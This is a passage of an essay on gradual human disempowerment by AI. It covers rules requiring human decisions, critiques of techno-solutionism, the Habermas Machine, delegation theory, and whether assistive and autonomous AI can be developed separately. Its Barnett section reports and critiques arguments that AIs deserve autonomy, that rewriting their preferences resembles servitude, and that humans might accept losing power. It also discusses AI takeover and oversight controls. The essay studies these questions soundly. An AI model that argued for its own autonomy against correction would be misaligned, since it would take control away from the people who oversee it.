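A requirement like this is also the main reply to the argument from competition. Law, liability and professional rules can bind every competitor at once. If all firms must keep the officer's hour, none can gain by dropping it. Liability works less directly, by making firms that delegate pay for the accidents that result.

Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind but don't expect them to last. Limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, and the larger those benefits are, the more firms gain by evading the limits, for example by keeping a person who signs without reading. Countries that adopt such limits could also fall behind those that don't, until the strongest economies are the ones whose people have the least influence. They conclude that the limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though these may still give people time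 to find something better.

In commercial flying, a rule has withstood pressure from manufacturers. EU law requires at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes. Airbus and Dassault pushed to allow one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rested, and European regulators were considering allowing this as early as 2027, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned simulator experiments and risk studies, and concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that, with present cockpits, one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. Gilbert (2025), in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, reports that the agency wants new technology before it goes further.

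Share trading is a field where a rule gave way. American rules used to stop fast electronic exchanges from ignoring a better price on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where people traded by hand. The rules didn't require anyone to use a human trader, but they sheltered an exchange that did. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, removed this protection for manual quotes, which nearly everyone who commented considered seriously outdated. The NYSE began offering fully automated access to its quotes the following year. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) gives the results for shares listed there:

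| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |

The NYSE's volume fell only slightly, from roughly 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion, but almost all the growth went to other venues. Relative to the NYSE, its rivals grew by a factor of about 1.67 a year, well above the 1.3 in the earlier calculation. Speed can't explain all of this, because the NYSE had automated by then and venues also competed on fees and services. The SEC cautioned that the figures don't show whether long-term investors were better or worse off.

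The bottleneck calculation helps explain why one rule lasted and the other didn't. A second pilot costs a salary but doesn't make the plane arrive later, whereas the people on the trading floor caused the delay. Aviation also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the pilot, and an inspector can easily count the people in a cockpit. So a rule requiring a human decision is most likely to last where the person adds little delay, mistakes are visibly terrible and cheating is hard to hide.

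Even the two-pilot rule is only a modest success for human decision-making, because it requires pilots to be present while the autopilot does most of the flying. Several of EASA's concerns were about a lone pilot's weaknesses, such as fatigue, grogginess after a nap and needing the toilet. A "smart cockpit" that could deal with those might reopen the question of whether two pilots are needed, since the rule is based on safety rather than a belief that people should be in charge.

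The rule in medicine may be starting to loosen too. Utah has given the company Doctronic a temporary exemption so that its AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out a three-phase review, and doctors check the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physician groups object that the scheme puts patients at risk, according to Fortune (2026). The state hopes to reduce costs and stop patients from running out of medicine, and real benefits like these make a limit hard to keep. The government that enforces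 the rule chose to make this exception, as the SEC did with manual quotes.

War is the hardest case, because no authority can bind every competitor. In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by early September. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the current directive, is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That would slow the adoption of unreliable autonomous weapons, but not of reliable ones. An American law wouldn't restrain Russia, and Senator Mike Rounds argues that US policy must take account of what adversaries are doing. A treaty could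 in principle cover both sides, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a drone had waited for a person's approval than to count the pilots in an airliner.

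## The case that better tools are the wrong remedy

Critics of techno-solutionism question whether better tools would give people more influence. Supporters of empowerment tools largely assume that they would, and hope to finish them in time. People who argue from competition largely assume it too, but doubt that the tools will stay tools for long. The critics argue that people often know what they want and still don't get it, because somebody with more power prefers things as they are.

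Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) gave this critique its best-known form. *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, Natasha Dow Schüll's interview with Morozov, quotes his description of solutionism as an ideology that recasts politics, public health, education and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Morozov adds that some of these may not be problems, because inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity can be useful. The vague wording of a parliamentary compromise, for instance, looks like bad drafting to an engineer, but it may be what allows both parties to vote for it.

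The critique now contains three claims, and each could be true without the others. One is that a tool redefines the problem. A council that buys software to speed up planning decisions has in effect defined its housing shortage as slow paperwork. If the real cause is that landowners are waiting for prices to rise, the software could work perfectly and still add few homes. Falling decision times might also make the shortage look more under control than it is.

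Another claim is that tools draw effort away from politics. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that presenting AI as a cure-all can divert investment, research and policy attention from other solutions. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, since it depends on what people would otherwise have done with the same time and money. A programmer who builds a fact-checker would probably not have become a union organiser. A foundation with a fixed budget for democracy is a better example, because whatever it spends on tools is unavailable for political work.

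The remaining claim is that a new tool doesn't change who owns the technology, so people who use it to challenge powerful companies may depend on those same companies to run it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes changing the owners, for example by turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits.

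### Headsets for citizens

Scholars of deliberative democracy, the theory that public decisions should come from reasoned discussion among citizens, have begun to argue about solutionism in their own field. Their favourite institution is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people selected by lot study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Because assemblies are expensive and small, many reformers hope AI will cut their cost and let many more people take part.

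The European Union's citizens' panels show how badly relying on better tools can go. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, an artist appeared as her own avatar and described virtual reality as a place where people could be truly equal. The organisers then gave participants headsets to meet in a virtual version of the European Commission. The headsets added little and made things harder for older people, and the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel recommended close cooperation with the private sector. At another panel that year, on studying and training abroad, the organisers used an image generator to create imaginary people whom the policy should help. Several of them were women of colour, a group largely missing from the room.

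These are examples of poor technology, so they are weak evidence about technology that works. At the same panels, simultaneous interpretation let people who shared no language talk to each other. But the critics' main objection would apply to good tools too. Participants in an assembly come and go home as individuals, and no party, trade union or movement has to fight for what they recommended. AI could multiply the number of participants without changing that. These critics would prefer to strengthen the organisations that do fight, and they welcome technology that helps, such as platforms owned by the people who work on them.

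### The Habermas Machine

This argument centres on the Habermas Machine, which Forethought cites as evidence that AI mediation is feasible. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in Britain. The researchers named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

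The participants, usually in groups of five, never spoke to each other. Given a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, each person had five minutes to write a private opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule combined the predictions to choose which drafts to show the group. The members then ranked those drafts themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner and voted again on revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

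To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues gave 75 groups a sixth member, who acted as mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

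The researchers also measured agreement within each group by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger. A 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split 60, and a unanimous group 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, the same increase as if one group in five had moved from 3–2 to 4–1 and the rest hadn't changed. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. However, groups converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or AI, who consults everyone privately.

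Finally, 200 people who matched the British population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly that covered nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions left out the expert evidence that assemblies normally hear, and the machine can't check facts, so these changes don't show that people became better informed.

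### Whether agreement was the right thing to measure

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers objects that the machine's designers decided what democracy is for before anyone took part. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If so, a good democracy lets the losers keep their standing and try again, rather than dissolving disagreement. A machine that searches for wording everyone can accept will tend to smooth over the conflicts that politics exists to fight out. The participants didn't choose the questions either. A language model wrote them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

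The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a different complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. The experiment didn't measure whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with, which he considers much of the point of deliberating. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think its author is neutral, which would make the machine a "consensus machine".

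Some of this criticism is misplaced. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change anyone's mind. People can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The revised statements also gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which counts against the suspicion that people preferred them because they were vague.

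Sætra's point about trust is harder to answer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper about the machine, reports that participants mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. But it acknowledges that a lack of trust between participants could undermine a policy when it is carried out, and that in much larger groups, a machine designed to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content.

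The participants could influence only a statement, which no minister had promised to act on. No company stood to lose money if five strangers agreed. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help people find wording they agree on, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would gain anything by agreeing.

### Which democratic functions a language model can serve

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) try to specify more exactly where such tools belong. They examine four uses of language models against six values of democracy. Democracy treats citizens as equals, makes those who govern answerable to them, and gives people a part in public life. It also lets opponents live together peacefully, gives them a chance to change each other's minds, and draws on what many people know.

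| Use of the model | Possible benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising public comments | Governments could take in far more of what people write | The summary may drop a rare but important point, and nobody can hold the model responsible |
| Combining opinions into a proposal | It may reveal a compromise | The losers can't inspect how the model reached the result |
| Standing in for a voter | It might follow the voter's wishes more faithfully than politicians do | The voter no longer takes part or learns from opponents |
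| Running a discussion | Online groups could manage without a human facilitator | Deliberation suffers more from a lack of willing citizens than from a lack of facilitators |

The strongest objection is to using language models to combine people's opinions. According to Lazar and Manuali, a procedure for settling conflicts between people's interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote, with protection for basic rights and permanent minorities, meets these conditions. Those who lose can see the count and understand why they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. When a neural network produces the result, they can't trace how it got there or be sure that nobody tampered with it. Lazar and Manuali think language models can't meet these conditions now and arguably never will.

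The Habermas Machine only partly avoids this objection. The members did vote on the statements, but a model chose which statements they could vote on. Lazar and Manuali's evidence that models summarise long documents badly comes from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may have fixed many of those faults. But greater accuracy wouldn't answer the objection about losers. Someone who loses their home to a road scheme needs to be able to challenge the decision, even if the software that recommended it is usually right.

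Lazar and Manuali also doubt that experiments like these would work as well in real politics. The participants discuss problems that mostly don't affect them, and nobody lobbies or threatens them. Almost any way of making decisions would look attractive under these conditions, including the representative democracy that reformers want to improve.

But Lazar and Manuali support using AI to improve what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. A model could translate for citizens who struggle with the national language, or choose social media posts without rewarding extremism. This covers many of the epistemic tools that Forethought wants. Forethought's AI facilitator is a borderline case. Lazar and Manuali should have little to object to if residents use it to work out a plan for the old factory site and the council then debates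 and votes on the plan, but they would object if the facilitator's draft replaced the vote.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate policy is the critics' favourite example of a problem that information hasn't solved. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the world already has the technology it needs and that renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels. They say economic structures, misinformation and vested interests prevent action, so AI could offer new solutions that nobody uses. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further, arguing that unsustainability is a problem of power and that AI will make it worse. On this view, even a perfectly helpful AI information system could only tell people what they already know.

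Technology can change whose interests prevail. Governments helped make solar power cheap, and cheap solar power created companies and workers with a stake in climate policy. *Power Couple* (2026) cites a well-known economic model in which good climate policy redirects innovation towards clean technology, and the transition continues even after governments relax the policy. It also cites research on how this can fail because infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investments tie an economy to fossil fuels. So tools and political efforts can make each other more effective, but a tool may achieve little alone.

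Tools that improve forecasts and public argument might help more with gradual disempowerment than with climate change, at least until people know what they want to demand. The central remedy for climate change, to stop burning fossil fuels, is well known. Nobody has an equally clear remedy for disempowerment, and many people haven't noticed the problem.

O'Neill and colleagues themselves prefer AI that people use as a tool to agents that make decisions for them. They disagree with Forethought mainly about the economy around the tools. They think companies competing for profit and growth will keep building the wrong kind of AI unless society changes those incentives.

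### Replies from people who accept much of the critique

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, a University of Southampton paper, Peixoto (2025) agrees that consensus alone achieves little. Most Americans support universal background checks for gun buyers, but Congress hasn't introduced them. Another assembly that reached the same conclusion would change nothing. Peixoto thinks AI might still help by making it easier for citizens to act together, which would make them harder for officials to ignore.

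For example, software could watch legislative calendars and tell a campaign that 5,000 more phone calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47% (the figures are invented). Other tools could show supporters how much everyone else is contributing, or find groups with an unexpected common interest, such as campaigners for affordable food and campaigners against waste who both want to change farm subsidies. Peixoto says that none of these tools exists at scale, and he fears that the people they threaten will get similar ones first and use them better. There is already some sign of this in the British government's adoption of Parlex, which uses MPs' past contributions in Parliament to predict how they will respond to a proposed policy.

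Peixoto's best evidence is the civil rights movement's use of telephone lines. In the early 1960s, activists in the American South often had to place long-distance calls through white operators, many of whom listened in or refused to connect them. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organisation, paid a flat monthly rate for lines that bypassed the operators, and used them to report violence and coordinate its response. The FBI tapped phones, as activists suspected, but the lines were still valuable because the movement decided who used them and for what. The lines helped people who were already organised, and Peixoto expects AI to likewise strengthen existing movements rather than create new ones.

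This is a good reply to the claim that tools necessarily draw effort away from politics. Activists can make phone calls and hold meetings, and each may make the other more useful. Wichers gives a recent example with AI. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its proposals, and received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but the responses showed that a sizeable minority doubted this was wise. Team Mirai chose to represent them and won 11 seats. Wichers approves because the chatbot didn't try to produce agreement and voters could reject what the party did with their answers. Nobody can tell how many of the party's votes were due to the chatbot.

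Still, Peixoto admits that people like him find it easier to design systems than to build movements, and that imagining new tools may displace the harder work. Citizens who act only when an app tells them where to go may never learn to negotiate, recover from defeat or judge when to apply pressure. So he would have the software point out opportunities and leave the tactics to organisers.

Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more optimistic about what the tools can already do. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), he expects them to let far more people deliberate, give participants simpler and more equal access to information, include people who can't attend meetings, and show what officials did with public advice. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of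 land. California is using similar tools to gather views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. These cases are better evidence that AI can let more people take part than that it can show what officials did with their advice, because reading the responses is much easier than acting on them.

Weinberg also thinks the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies lack staff who understand AI, buy systems they can't audit, and depend on a few private suppliers. He wants to fund fixes for those weaknesses before spending more on AI capabilities. Participants should be able to see how the software classified their comments and correct it, and a summariser that loses minority views more often than a human does should be disqualified. People who want to build tools and people who distrust them could both support most of this.

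### Winning against someone powerful

The two sides could settle part of their disagreement by looking at decisions that a powerful party opposed. Suppose the residents use an AI facilitator to agree on housing for the factory site. If nobody else wants the land and the council accepts, the tool has only saved them time in meetings. If a warehouse company has lobbied for the site and loses, that is evidence for the toolmakers, particularly if residents in similar towns without the tool keep losing. The evidence would be stronger if the residents stayed organised and won again without the software.

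The critics' case would be stronger if institutions regularly accepted AI-assisted recommendations on harmless subjects and ignored them on contentious ones. Peixoto contrasts letting citizens deliberate about bicycle lanes with leaving public transport contracts to boardrooms and lobbyists. The case would also be stronger if organisations lost members after adopting the tools, or if funders cut their support for campaigns to pay for software.

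The AI examples so far don't pass this test. The Habermas Machine had no decision to influence, Team Mirai won seats but has too few to set tax policy, and Weinberg doesn't say whether the residents of Fort Collins changed the outcome. Ireland's assembly on abortion, whose 99 members worked without AI, comes closer. It helped to end decades of political deadlock, but its proposals became law only after about 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum. That suggests a tool is more likely to matter where its users can force a binding vote.

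Good evidence will take time to collect. If a tool raised the share of such campaigns that succeed from 20% to 30%, a large effect, researchers would need to follow about 300 campaigns with it and 300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planning disputes are common enough for that, but fights over how to tax AI companies or who controls their computing power are much rarer. For the decisions that matter most for gradual disempowerment, people will probably have to judge the tool from a handful of disputed cases.

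## The case that delegation need not be a loss

Some people argue that delegation need not be a loss, although people who want to build tools, people who argue from competition and critics of techno-solutionism mostly treat it as one. A house buyer, for example, usually hires a solicitor to check the title and draft the contract. The buyer hands over dozens of decisions they would probably have made badly, and gets the house. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar point about AI. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the aims people want it to, could increase their effective control, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

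Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that power over people doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent to this and it helps their careers. Bales thinks power over people disempowers them when it is illegitimate, plausibly because the holder could use it against their interests. He calls this domination, and distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose influence over the direction of civilisation. Hiring a solicitor involves none of these. But a society that handed everything to benevolent machines could give its members comfortable lives and still disenfranchise them all.

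### When delegating pays

Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, helps explain when delegation is safe. When a client hires a solicitor, the client is the principal and the solicitor is the agent, which in economics means anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, not only software. The solicitor knows more than the client and may want something different, such as a larger fee. The client therefore gains only if the solicitor's extra skill is worth more than the fee, the effort of checking the work and any losses that checking fails to prevent. Clients limit their losses by choosing among rival solicitors, checking the work and dismissing anyone who does it badly.

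People often can't check how well a job is being done even when they delegate it to another person. Suppose a fund manager trails the market by 1% a year on average, while luck typically moves the fund's result by 5% a year in either direction. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so a saver would need about (2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100 years of results to be reasonably sure that the manager was bad. Savers cope because regulators inspect the firms, auditors count the money and index funds offer a cheap alternative. So people can do well by delegating to someone they can't assess, as long as somebody else can assess that person.

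Choosing an agent may be easier when the agent is an AI, because a buyer can first test it on 1,000 old cases, which nobody could ask of a solicitor. The resulting score can mislead, though. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) points out that a system with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so that the buyer can give it those tasks and keep the rest, or it might fail unpredictably at any task, three times in ten. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished the two. The team also measured reliability separately in models released over about two years, and found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

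Checking depends on whether the checker can recognise a mistake. Suppose Edmonton audited a random 5% of its 2,563 automatic housing permits, about 128, and 1% of all the permits were wrong (both rates are invented). Auditors who recognised every mistake would have a 72% chance of finding at least one. If the software's reasoning were so hard to follow that they recognised only one mistake in ten, their chance would fall to 12%, and a clean audit would be very weak evidence that the permits were right. A tape measure is usually enough to check a garage, but if an AI set a country's interest rates, its mistakes might take years to show, and economists might never agree that they were mistakes. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, though a checker built on the same model may miss the same mistakes.

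A council could replace one AI with another without recovering any expertise of its own, just as a client who sacks a solicitor can hire another without learning the law. Sahoo worries about lost skill because dismissal might seem to require people who can take the work back. The option of replacement is a fair reply, as long as the rival systems don't all fail in the same way. But it helps only the council. The homeowner who wants a garage didn't hire the software and can't dismiss it, and the officials who can may be quite happy with it.

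Delegation is therefore most clearly an exercise of agency when people hand over their own affairs, see the results fairly soon and can get an independent opinion. Delegating household bills meets these conditions, but most of the decisions that worry Kulveit and colleagues don't, such as how a state treats citizens it no longer needs.

### The decline of the aristocracy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, goes much further in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025). He argues that humanity could lose most of its relative power and that this could be a good outcome if it happened peacefully. In a peaceful decline, as he defines it, humans' share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, perhaps to a very low level, but AI systems don't attack people, impoverish them or strip them of their rights.

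His precedent is the landowning aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position over the following one or two centuries. Many aristocrats stayed rich or grew richer, some by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. The same arithmetic could apply to humanity. If the economy grew fiftyfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 10%, their income would still be five times what it was. If their share fell to 1%, it would halve. (Even the better case assumes that AI-run businesses don't bid up the price of land and energy faster than people's incomes grow.)

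This shows only that the decline might be harmless, but Barnett thinks it could be good, because the AIs would benefit too. In his view, whether a being deserves freedom should depend on the kind of mind it has, not on whether that mind is biological. He expects advanced AIs to have complex preferences and probably some morally relevant form of consciousness. He also leans towards preference utilitarianism, which holds that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. He therefore sees little reason to deny such AIs the freedom we give children to grow up, pursue their own aims and become powerful.

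He also asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer their children to be servants, and who can forcibly rewrite the children's preferences if the children ever want anything else. Most of us would be horrified, yet he thinks many alignment researchers propose much the same for AI. He also repeats his practical argument from *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI with a legal way to pursue its aims has less reason to seize power by force.

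David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In an interview with Wiblin, he says that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth, while kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Historians could settle how many aristocrats shared in the growth, but why any of them could matters more for the analogy with AI. English landowners kept the protection of the courts, which the new industrialists also needed, and until 1911 the House of Lords could veto laws. In Russia, that protection disappeared after 1917, and the nobility lost their estates and many were killed.

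Humans would need similar protection for as long as AIs were more powerful. A defender of Barnett can say that the law already protects individuals, even though each is far weaker than everyone else combined. That is true, but the people who enforce the law today want its protection for themselves. AIs might need property rights among themselves without needing to extend them to humans.

One commenter on Barnett's post doubts that AIs would rise as industrial society did, because the aristocrats' relative decline depended on other people earning wages. If anyone can copy an AI cheaply, competition may push its wages down to the cost of running it, while humans start out owning everything. Barnett replies that AIs might earn more than that, at least until they saturate the labour market. If the commenter is right, AIs would stay poor and their owners would gain the power, a less attractive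 prospect than the one Barnett defends.

In another post, Barnett compares people's fear of AI to the fear that hunter-gatherers might have felt about farming. This seems to me a worse precedent for his argument than the aristocracy, because farmers took over most of the land and few hunter-gatherer societies survive.

 

Barnett can answer that farming eventually supported far more people, and that their lives count too. He would say the same of AIs. But if AIs have no interests of their own, the moral half of his case fails, leaving only the claim that people might be richer even with less power.

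### A technology that spreads over decades

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is a short race. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a better model changes little until companies build products on it, people learn to use them and organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners who just swapped steam power for electricity gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines.

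Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in testing, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that a person who must approve every action usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less careful competitor. But they regard approving every action as an extreme form of control. People can also audit a system, watch for unusual behaviour, restrict what it can access, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI in these ways, mainly because badly controlled AI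 makes too many expensive mistakes. If they are right, toolmakers have decades to do their work, and people can delegate a great deal without losing control. However, their analysis excludes military AI, the hardest case.

Their predictions about employment have held up so far. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson noted that American economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this by dividing knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the second step. Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work, so even instant coding would make the whole job just 1.5 times faster. Regulated fields such as aviation and medicine have also mostly adopted AI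 slowly, as the 2025 essay predicted.

The essay's account of what AI can do has held up less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A year later, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) described a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to tackle the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Narayanan told an audience in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Proofs are easy to verify, so these exceptions fit his view that AI does best where someone can check the answer. He said his explanations for the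 gap were hypotheses that still needed testing.

The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab. In November, the evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

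Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a laboratory may double its pace without hospitals and councils speeding up. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Less than two years of evidence also can't confirm a prediction about decades. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The electricity comparison doesn't rule out his view, because a capable enough AI might be able to redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do.

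### Keeping the power to take decisions back

All these defenders of delegation assume that people can reverse it at some stage. The solicitor's client must be able to end the arrangement. Barnett wants to give AIs freedom gradually and restrict them if they prove dangerous, so people must still have the power to restrict them. His plan depends on that power mainly during the transition, and he would later trust the law to protect humans.

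Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. He also warns against a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had.

The power to take delegated work back costs money to maintain. A council that wants to be able to drop its planning software has to keep officers who can work without it, or pay a second supplier whose system works differently, even in years when neither seems necessary. It could test whether it still has this power by switching the software off for a week each year. If decisions slowed but continued, the council could still take the work back, but if they stopped, it would need to retrain its officers before handing over anything else.

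## Whether the two kinds of AI can be developed separately

A plan to build empowerment tools ahead of autonomous agents assumes that developers can improve the tools without improving the agents just as much. Whether they can depends on what makes the two different. The difference might be in the trained model (the network and the billions of numbers it has learned) or in the training objective (what developers rewarded during training). It might be in the product, which adds instructions, an interface and a set of permitted actions. Or it might be only in the rules of the organisation that uses the product, such as who must approve what.

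The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022) distinguished AI that complements workers from AI that replaces them, but a single system can do both. A coding assistant may complement the programmer who uses it and replace another whom her employer would otherwise have hired.

### One model in two jobs

Suppose a council licenses one general language model for two offices. In the planning office, the model is instructed never to recommend a decision and to ask the officer about anything an application leaves unclear, such as whether a proposed garage would block a neighbour's light. In the parking office, the same model reads appeals against fines, decides them and sends the letters. The parking office's version needs different instructions, a connection to the payment system and permission to use it, but no retraining. In an afternoon, the council could set up the model to decide planning applications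 instead of questioning the officer about them.

Developers already test models in both roles. Cognition's *SWE-1* (2025) introduces a model for the code editor Windsurf and describes two tests of it. One starts partway through a task and scores how well the model handles the user's next request. The other gives the model a whole task to complete without help and checks whether the code works. The company wanted high scores on both.

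If an adviser and an agent use the same general model, a donor who pays to improve the model's reasoning improves both. A plan to advance only the adviser has to focus on features the agent needs less, such as a display that lets the officer check each claim against the original map. *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model*, by lilyzhng, describes two ways to make AI collaborate better. Developers can train collaboration into the model, or design the software around it so that a person can redirect it mid-task. That software is easier to improve without also improving agents, but it is easier to replace.

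### Mechanize's argument that assistance is a phase

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, rejects the idea of advancing only one kind of AI. Its co-founder Matthew Barnett, writing with Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *The future of AI is already written*, calls the decision between agents and tools a "false choice". They argue that somebody will build agents that replace workers whatever anyone else does.

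Barnett and his co-founders begin with the history of invention, from which they conclude that technologies appear soon after they become possible, in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigated farms, currency and standing armies.

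They then argue that societies can give up a technology only if something else does the job nearly as well. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was comparable. AI that does whole jobs would be more like the weapons, since a country without it would fall behind. To illustrate its advantage, they point out that a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They accept that AI will assist people in the short run, while it can't yet do whole jobs. Their argument resembles Gwern's but adds that nobody can change the order of events.

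Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, so a society can have an idea and not develop it. He also cites solar power, which needed years of support before it could compete. He thinks Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit engineers if its goal were inevitable. That last point is weak, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to make the outcome happen sooner.

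The history is stronger evidence for their claim that someone will eventually automate most work than for their claim about order. If two people invent the telephone at once, that shows neither was essential, but not which of two feasible inventions had to come first. Forethought's plan requires changing the order by only months. The cleaning example also leaves out decisions whose value depends on who makes them, such as voting, where having machines fill in the ballots would defeat the purpose.

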